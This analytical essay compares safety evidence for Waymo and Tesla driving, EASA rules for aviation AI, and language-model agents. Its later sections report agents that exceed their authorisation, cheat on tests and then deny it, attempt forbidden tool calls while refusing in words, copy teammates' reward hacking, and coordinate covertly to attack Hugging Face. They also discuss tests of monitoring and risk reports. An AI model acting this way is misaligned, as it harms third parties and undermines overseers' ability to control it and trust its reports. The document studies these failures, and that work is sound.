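The last row implies three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Even allowing for chance, the data suggest a reduction of about 85% or more.

The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would occur over that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison, and Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software, vehicles and service areas.

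Waymo's benchmark for human drivers uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This is much fairer than a national average, which would mix city streets with rural highways. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would show about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, rather than 82% fewer.

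The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk and distracted people, and many of them drive older cars. Comparing Waymo with them is the right way to estimate how robotaxis change current road safety, but it can't show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo would like to compare its cars with such drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo's advantage is much smaller in some kinds of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 169. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, and a car has few ways to avoid being hit from behind. To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so it would not count a collision between two other drivers who swerved to avoid one of its taxis.

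Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and journals have reviewed earlier versions of the method. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see other limits, including that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The cities in the comparison also get little snow. The record is therefore strong evidence about safety in the places and conditions it covers, though weaker evidence about safety on freeways or in a Denver winter.

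### What the crash rates missed

A good crash record isn't enough to show that driverless cars are safe. On September 22, 2025, for example, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop sign, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month, after media reports of a similar violation. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

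The recall covered software released from August 20, 2025, until a new version replaced it on November 5. Millions of safe miles driven with earlier versions were weak evidence of how that software would handle school buses. The violations also would not have appeared in the crash rates unless a car hit someone.

The update did not end the problem. The NTSB is examining an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, along with similar ones. According to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), investigators reported that a mistake by a remote assistant let one of the cars pass a stopped bus. The car had no driver, but its safety still partly depended on a person's judgment.

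Eleven days after the January incident, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, which does not mean the Waymo car was at fault. A human driver might have hit the child too, perhaps at a higher speed.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has logged far more miles than Waymo, but a person was supposed to be watching during almost all of them. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day with it in early 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January that the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving, Electrek reports. He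 had previously suggested 6 billion.

Musk's target is for data to develop the system, and driving that many miles could certainly help engineers find unusual situations. But supervised miles, however many, do not show how the car would perform without its driver.

Tesla also uses the supervised miles to promote FSD as safer than human driving. These are its figures for major collisions, from slightly different dates in 2026:

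| How the car was driven | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD, supervised | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features such as emergency braking | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| Average US vehicle, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 |

FSD looks eight times as safe as the average US vehicle, but only 2.4 times as safe as a Tesla with active safety features. Much of the larger gap therefore seems to come from the car, its safety features or its owners. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid. *Article 39*, a Tesla document supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, puts the reduction in major collisions at 40% to 69% compared with Teslas that have active safety features, depending on the type of road.

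In June 2026, two US senators criticised Tesla's figures in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they argued that Tesla had compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with a federal estimate of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. The federal category includes many less severe crashes, which makes the average driver look worse. Tesla replies on its website that the tow-away data are the closest match for the severity of the crashes it tracks. The senators pointed out that federal data also include a separate category for airbag crashes, which would be a closer match.

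They also objected that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. Some severe crashes may also destroy the equipment that reports them. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, dismissed Tesla's report as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

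A rough check suggests that Tesla's collision rate for FSD may be about right, even if the comparisons are poor. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in federal reports from January to September 2026. At 20 million miles a day, owners would have driven about 5.5 billion miles, or 5.7 million per crash. This is close to Tesla's figure of 5.3 million, although both figures rely on Tesla to report its crashes.

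But even a correct rate would describe the car and its driver together, and Tesla's collision figures can't show how many collisions drivers prevent. If drivers prevent seven out of every eight major collisions that FSD would otherwise have, removing them would raise the rate from one per 5.3 million miles to one per 660,000, which is Tesla's figure for the US average. If they prevent nine out of ten, the driverless car would have more major collisions per mile than the average.

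Supervised driving has also exposed a possible weakness that would matter more without a driver. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or other conditions have impaired its cameras, and whether it fails to warn the driver in time. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. A driver might see through the fog or slow down without a warning, but a driverless car would have to detect the problem and stop by itself.

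### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. In July, it said that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Even if this means that there were no major collisions, the record proves little. Kalra and Paddock's method rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate worse than one major collision per 127,000 miles, which is about five times the rate Tesla gives for the average US vehicle.

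By the end of September, the driverless fleet had driven nearly 2 million miles and had 24 reported crashes, according to Motorhead. Nine of these happened between May and July, so Tesla's July statement is true only if Tesla didn't consider the crashes up to that point "notable". That is possible, because companies must report even minor contact.

The 24 crashes also don't support Motorhead's headline that the robotaxis are less safe than human drivers, because human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Motorhead mentions only one injury crash among the 24. Based on Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have six or seven injury crashes over 2 million miles, so a single one would be encouraging if the count is complete. But they would have only about 0.3 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, so Tesla's record provides almost no evidence about how often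 its robotaxis have crashes that severe.

Remote workers also did some of the driving. In five Tesla robotaxi crashes, three of them since January 22, a remote worker was steering the car. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the worker took over. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Tesla would need to report remotely driven miles separately to show how well its cars drive alone.

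The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin on September 3, 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of service. Only four happened on driverless robotaxi trips, all at about 5 mph or less (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). Both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard.

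The three records therefore support different decisions:

| Record | Distance | Who could prevent a crash | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 271.3 million miles by June 2026 | The car, with some remote advice | Driverless service in similar places with similar software |
| Tesla, supervised | More than 8.2 billion miles by early 2026 | The car and its driver | Supervised driving |
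| Tesla, driverless | Nearly 2 million miles by September 2026 | The car, with some remote driving | Early driverless service, but with little evidence on severe crashes |

Like Tesla, Waymo started without a long driverless record. Tesla's evidence is weaker than Waymo's, so outsiders have much less reason to think that its cars are safe, though this doesn't prove that they are dangerous.

The American regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so its data can't be used to calculate crash rates. Tesla also withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how these redactions limit what the public can learn. The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road types and dangerous events that don't end in a crash,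 such as passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance.

### How EASA sets the evidence for aircraft

Aviation regulators have never relied on test flights alone. Certification rules for large airliners require engineers to show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic as for cars, proving this with test flights would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed, built and tested the system.

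In conventional development, engineers can trace each part of the software to a written requirement, but they can't do this for the millions of numbers inside a trained network, whose behaviour depends on its training data. EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which adds evidence about how the developers collected and labelled the data, trained the model and tested it on data not used in training.

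One of EASA's worked cases is a visual landing guidance system developed with the company Daedalean, in which a neural network uses camera images to locate the runway. Suppose an aircraft maker could use its output in three ways. The table is an illustration, since a real applicant would need a full safety assessment to determine how severe each failure could be:

| Use of the runway position | EASA level | If the position is wrong | Evidence needed |
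|---|---|---|---|
| A symbol on the pilot's display in clear weather | 1A | The pilot sees the real runway and ignores the symbol | Accuracy in the declared conditions, and a display that pilots understand |
| The same symbol in poor visibility | 1A | The pilot may follow it towards the ground | Much more rigorous development and testing, and evidence that pilots can recognise a bad position |
| Guidance that the autopilot follows while the pilot supervises | 2A | The aircraft may descend before the pilot notices | The same rigour, and evidence that the pilot can monitor the landing and break it off in time |

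The first two uses have the same AI level, but a failure in the second could be far more serious. The third differs from the second in who acts, so the applicant must add evidence about how the pilot and the machine share control. Because EASA adjusts its requirements for both differences, an AI level alone would be a poor guide to how much evidence a system needs.

As with a pedestrian detector, tests of the network's accuracy still apply to the third use if conditions stay the same. But tests of whether pilots notice a misplaced symbol would not show whether they can interrupt an automatic descent.

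The applicant must also show that the test data represent real operations. A camera may record thousands of images during a single approach, but they all show the same runway in nearly the same light. A million images from 50 approaches are therefore much weaker evidence than a million independent images would be. EASA's MLEAP research project on approving machine learning studied how to assess whether data are complete and representative, and whether a model copes with small changes in its input.

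### What the draft rules cover

EASA's concept papers are guidance, but the agency has begun turning them into rules. On November 10, 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act.

The proposal covers Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) or find patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised learning). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA plans to extend the framework later to generative AI and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

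Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper extends the draft guidance to Level 3 machines, which act with little supervision, while EASA's proposed rules still cover only supervised machines. The draft gives manufacturers early notice, but a company that wants to fly a Level 3 system can't yet rely on settled rules.

### When checking replaces approval

EASA's 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators also covers AI tools used by approved organisations, such as maintenance companies. Such a tool may not need qualification, the process of showing that it is reliable enough for its job, if people or other systems fully and independently verify its output. If the organisation relies on the output without that verification, EASA would require qualification to a standard that matches the risk.

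Checking an AI's answer with a separate program is sensible when the answer is much easier to check than to produce. An AI tool might search millions of possible flight plans for the cheapest one. A separate, well-tested program can then calculate whether the chosen plan has enough fuel and clears the terrain. If the program checks every safety requirement, it doesn't matter much how the AI found the plan.

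Checking is harder when the tool's job is to find something. EASA's worked cases include software that looks for damage in X-ray and ultrasound images of aircraft parts. Suppose such a tool examines 1,000 cracked parts and misses 5% of the cracks, while an inspector working alone misses 10%:

| How the inspector checks | Cracks that both miss |
|---|---|
| Examines every image without seeing the tool's result, and makes unrelated mistakes | 5 |
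| Does the same, but misses half of the cracks that the tool missed because they are faint | 25 |
| Examines only the images that the tool flagged | At least 50 |

In the third case, the inspector may check every alert carefully and still verify only half of the tool's output, because not flagging an image is also an output. In the second case, a separate person verifies all of the output, yet five times as many cracks get through as in the first. Similarly, Anthropic's testers and its automated check tended to miss the same dangerous commands. An inspector who sees the tool's marks before looking at the image would be even less independent.

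A second AI tool in the inspector's place could have the same weakness if both tools learned from similar images. An organisation would also rely on the second tool's output, so that tool should itself need qualification unless something else verifies that output.

The exemption in effect assumes that inspectors catch close to 100% of the tool's errors. EASA is right that qualifying every tool would waste effort, and in the same paper it tells regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic. But a company saves money by claiming that its staff verify everything, and a signature on each result doesn't show that they do. A regulator could ask the company to plant images of known cracks among ordinary ones and report how many of the cracks missed by the tool were found by its inspectors.

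## Whether language models that answer safely also act safely

EASA asks for new evidence when an aircraft maker connects a network's output to the autopilot. AI developers make a similar change when they turn a chatbot into an agent by giving its language model tools, which are functions for actions such as deleting files or making payments. Many safety tests measure only whether a model refuses harmful requests in chat, and a good score on them is weak evidence that the agent will act safely. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavior Beyond Text* that five models with tools took unsafe actions on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat.

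### What changes when a model has tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a full disk. If someone asked the model in chat whether it is risky to delete files without checking them, it would almost certainly answer yes. But nobody asks that during the task. The agent lists the folders, finds a large one that looks old and deletes it. No single step resembles a harmful request, and an early mistake can lead to worse ones, as in self-driving software. A bad answer does no harm until someone acts on it, but the agent may have deleted the folder before the user reads the log. Agents also read web pages, files and emails written by strangers, which can contain instructions the user never gave.

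Users and developers judge agents largely by whether they finish the task, which can reward cutting corners. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The model was deliberately given internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so the test does not show how often customers would see such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and similar incidents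 partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### The same requests in chat and with tools

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, even though the model refused the same requests in chat. However, people had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the figure may reflect the rewriting as well as the agent's tools.

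Gupta and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to a model in chat and again with tools. They used a fixed set of rules to check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or moving money without an approval number. The last column below is calculated from the rates they published.

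| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on requests it had refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |

A company choosing between Qwen and Llama by their chat refusals would have seen almost no difference, but when the models had tools, Qwen acted unsafely on 54% of all the harmful requests and Llama on 29%.

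Every model was still less likely to act unsafely on a request it had refused in chat than on one it had not refused, although the difference was small for Qwen and Command R. A chat test can therefore help identify which requests are most dangerous for a given model, even if it is a poor way to choose between models.

Some of the gap may come from wording, because the versions with tools specified which tools to use and the chat versions mentioned none. Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found a pattern of activity that was stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented some unsafe tool calls, mostly because the model made no call. This suggests that training a model to refuse in chat only partly affects its decisions about tools.

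Larger commercial models have the same problem. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models from early 2026 in 17,420 runs, most of them designed to get the model to misuse sensitive data or systems. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided every forbidden tool call in 80% of the harmful runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. A reminder to check that each action was authorised raised these figures to 95% for Claude and 38% to 73% for the others.

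Claude did well mainly because it made no tool calls in 74% of these runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude led mostly because it avoided tools, not because it had better judgment about which calls to make. That seems too harsh, because making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and excluding those runs removes many of Claude's correct decisions. It would be more useful to test whether a model that holds back from harmful requests still uses its tools for legitimate ones.

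The study also found that models sometimes refused a request in words but still attempted it through tool calls. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, and in 211 of them it had already attempted a forbidden call. In some of these runs it may have looked up private records and then declined to reveal them, which is better than revealing them but still a breach. An overseer who read only the final message would have thought the model had behaved well.

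### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models on 328 situations in which earlier agents had done something risky with simulated tools. Each situation became three tests:

| What the model had to do | Share of cases passed, by model |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a short description of the action was risky | More than 98% |
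| Judge whether the full record of the agent's actions was risky | 60% to 88% |
| Continue the task from just before the risky action, and do it safely | 5% to 26% |

The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose situations where agents had already gone wrong, so low scores on the third test are unsurprising. In the first two tests the right answer was always that the action was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The models tested are also more than a year old. But the results show that a model can describe a danger correctly and then fail to avoid it.

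In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's transcripts, Claude recognised that a user was trying to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four sets of live passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop anything improper. The controls did stop it in that run, but the researchers had removed them in other runs, where the same calls would have gone through. A rough keyword search found the same pattern of identifying the risk and then proceeding in 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs.

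Asking an agent afterwards what it did is not a reliable check either. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

A model's knowledge of risk becomes more useful when another copy of the model applies it. Tang and colleagues had a second copy review each action the agent proposed, working from a short description of the situation. The average share of cases handled safely rose from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% when they only reminded the agent about safety. All of these cases were risky, so the results do not show how many harmless actions the reviewer would block.

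Evidence from a model's answers is most likely to carry over to agents when the model reviews actions, because a reviewer answers a question about somebody else's action, which is close to what the first two tests measure. The automated check in Claude Code, which blocked 89% of the planted commands, does similar work. A developer could reasonably use tests of a model's answers to choose a reviewer, but would need tests of its actions to choose the agent.

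### How often current agents cheat

Many current models have now been tested on how they act. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

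In results published by early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same company can also differ a lot. Gray Swan's reports on two Gemini 4 models, dated six days apart, give rates of 18.6% for Hydrogen and 8.0% for Neon.

For three of these models, the tracker also shows how often a single attempt got past their safeguards against helping with weapons, which is mainly a test of answers:

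| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken | Biological weapons safeguards broken | Cheated as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order on all three tests. This may be because companies that work hard on refusals also work hard on how their agents act. Good answers would then be a sign of good actions, even if they did not cause them. But with only three models, two of them from the same company, the matching order could easily be a coincidence.

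A low cheating rate may also apply only to the tasks and instructions tested. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that they cheated 33.0% of the time. The strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheaters would fail, reduced this to 8.5%. Four of the models cheated more when instructions against cheating were added.

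Models may also behave better because they notice that someone is testing them. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests because of better training or because they recognised the test. If they recognised it, their good behaviour is poor evidence of how they would act in real work.

### From one agent to a team

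Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and a test of one agent may not predict what the team will do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told that the software should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

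Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Staying within budget meant treating at most 14 people, and so missing at least half the cases. Catching 95% of cases meant spending at least $1,445 a patient. No software could do both, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

In the teams, a manager agent split the work among eight programmer agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore could not have predicted how safe a team would be on one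 task from the model's capability or its result on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Each programmer agent had one part of the software to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished product on real data, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered the harm and tried to fix it reduced the estimated gap across all five models from 24 points to 4. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

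Letting the agents chat as a group or review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product, let it change any part, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. It gave one agent knowledge of the whole system and power over it, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for human overseers. The study covered only Anthropic's models, so teams of other companies' models may respond differently.

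Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's work was labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, and most copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with no examples to copy, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. An overseer who catches a cheat but leaves it in the shared record may therefore stop that one case without stopping other agents from copying it.

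Something similar happened outside a planned experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. A test of one isolated agent could not have revealed this cooperation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which helped the group achieve things that none could have managed alone.

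### Low risk because of limited capability

Developers also make safety claims about a model's behaviour in general, not just on particular tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent milder forms from causing catastrophe. According to a personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

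METR reviewed the argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though METR states that none of its conclusions were changed.

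The reason for the low rating matters because the risk depends on three things:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model attempts it × chance that it is capable of it × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 0.1% chance that it is capable of acting on them, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives a 0.005% chance of harm, or one in 20,000, which stays low even if the estimates for aims and safeguards are badly wrong. If a later model has a 10% chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the chance of harm rises 100-fold to 0.5%. Errors in the other two estimates then matter much more, and the earlier model's safety record is no reason to trust the later one.

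The other two figures may also get worse. A more capable model may be better at evading monitoring. It may also be better at recognising tests, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative.

Limited capability is still a sound reason for accepting a particular model. Nobody has to know the model's aims, and capability is usually easier to test than intentions, provided the model does not hide what it can do. But the argument has to be made again for each new model, and it may soon no longer hold. METR, which had much fuller access, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning that AI is automating AI research. The blog commentary on Anthropic's report adds that the company's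 best task-based tests of this ability have "saturated". Once models score near the maximum, a test can no longer show how far they are from a dangerous level.

Anthropic's own report lists among its limitations that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale" and that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. The report's case rests partly on capability, but also on experience with earlier models, tests of the current ones and monitoring of how Anthropic's staff use them. Experience with earlier models is useful if each new model is similar to the last, but that is uncertain when training methods and capabilities change quickly.

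Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, for cases in which a model had reached the internet and misused it (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The scan found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, all already known to Anthropic, and nothing else as serious. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

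The scan is evidence that such incidents were rare, but four in 481 million does not measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and the first stage of the scan passed only 9.2 million on for closer review. Claude did that review, so it could have missed misconduct that Claude models tend not to recognise. An earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident.
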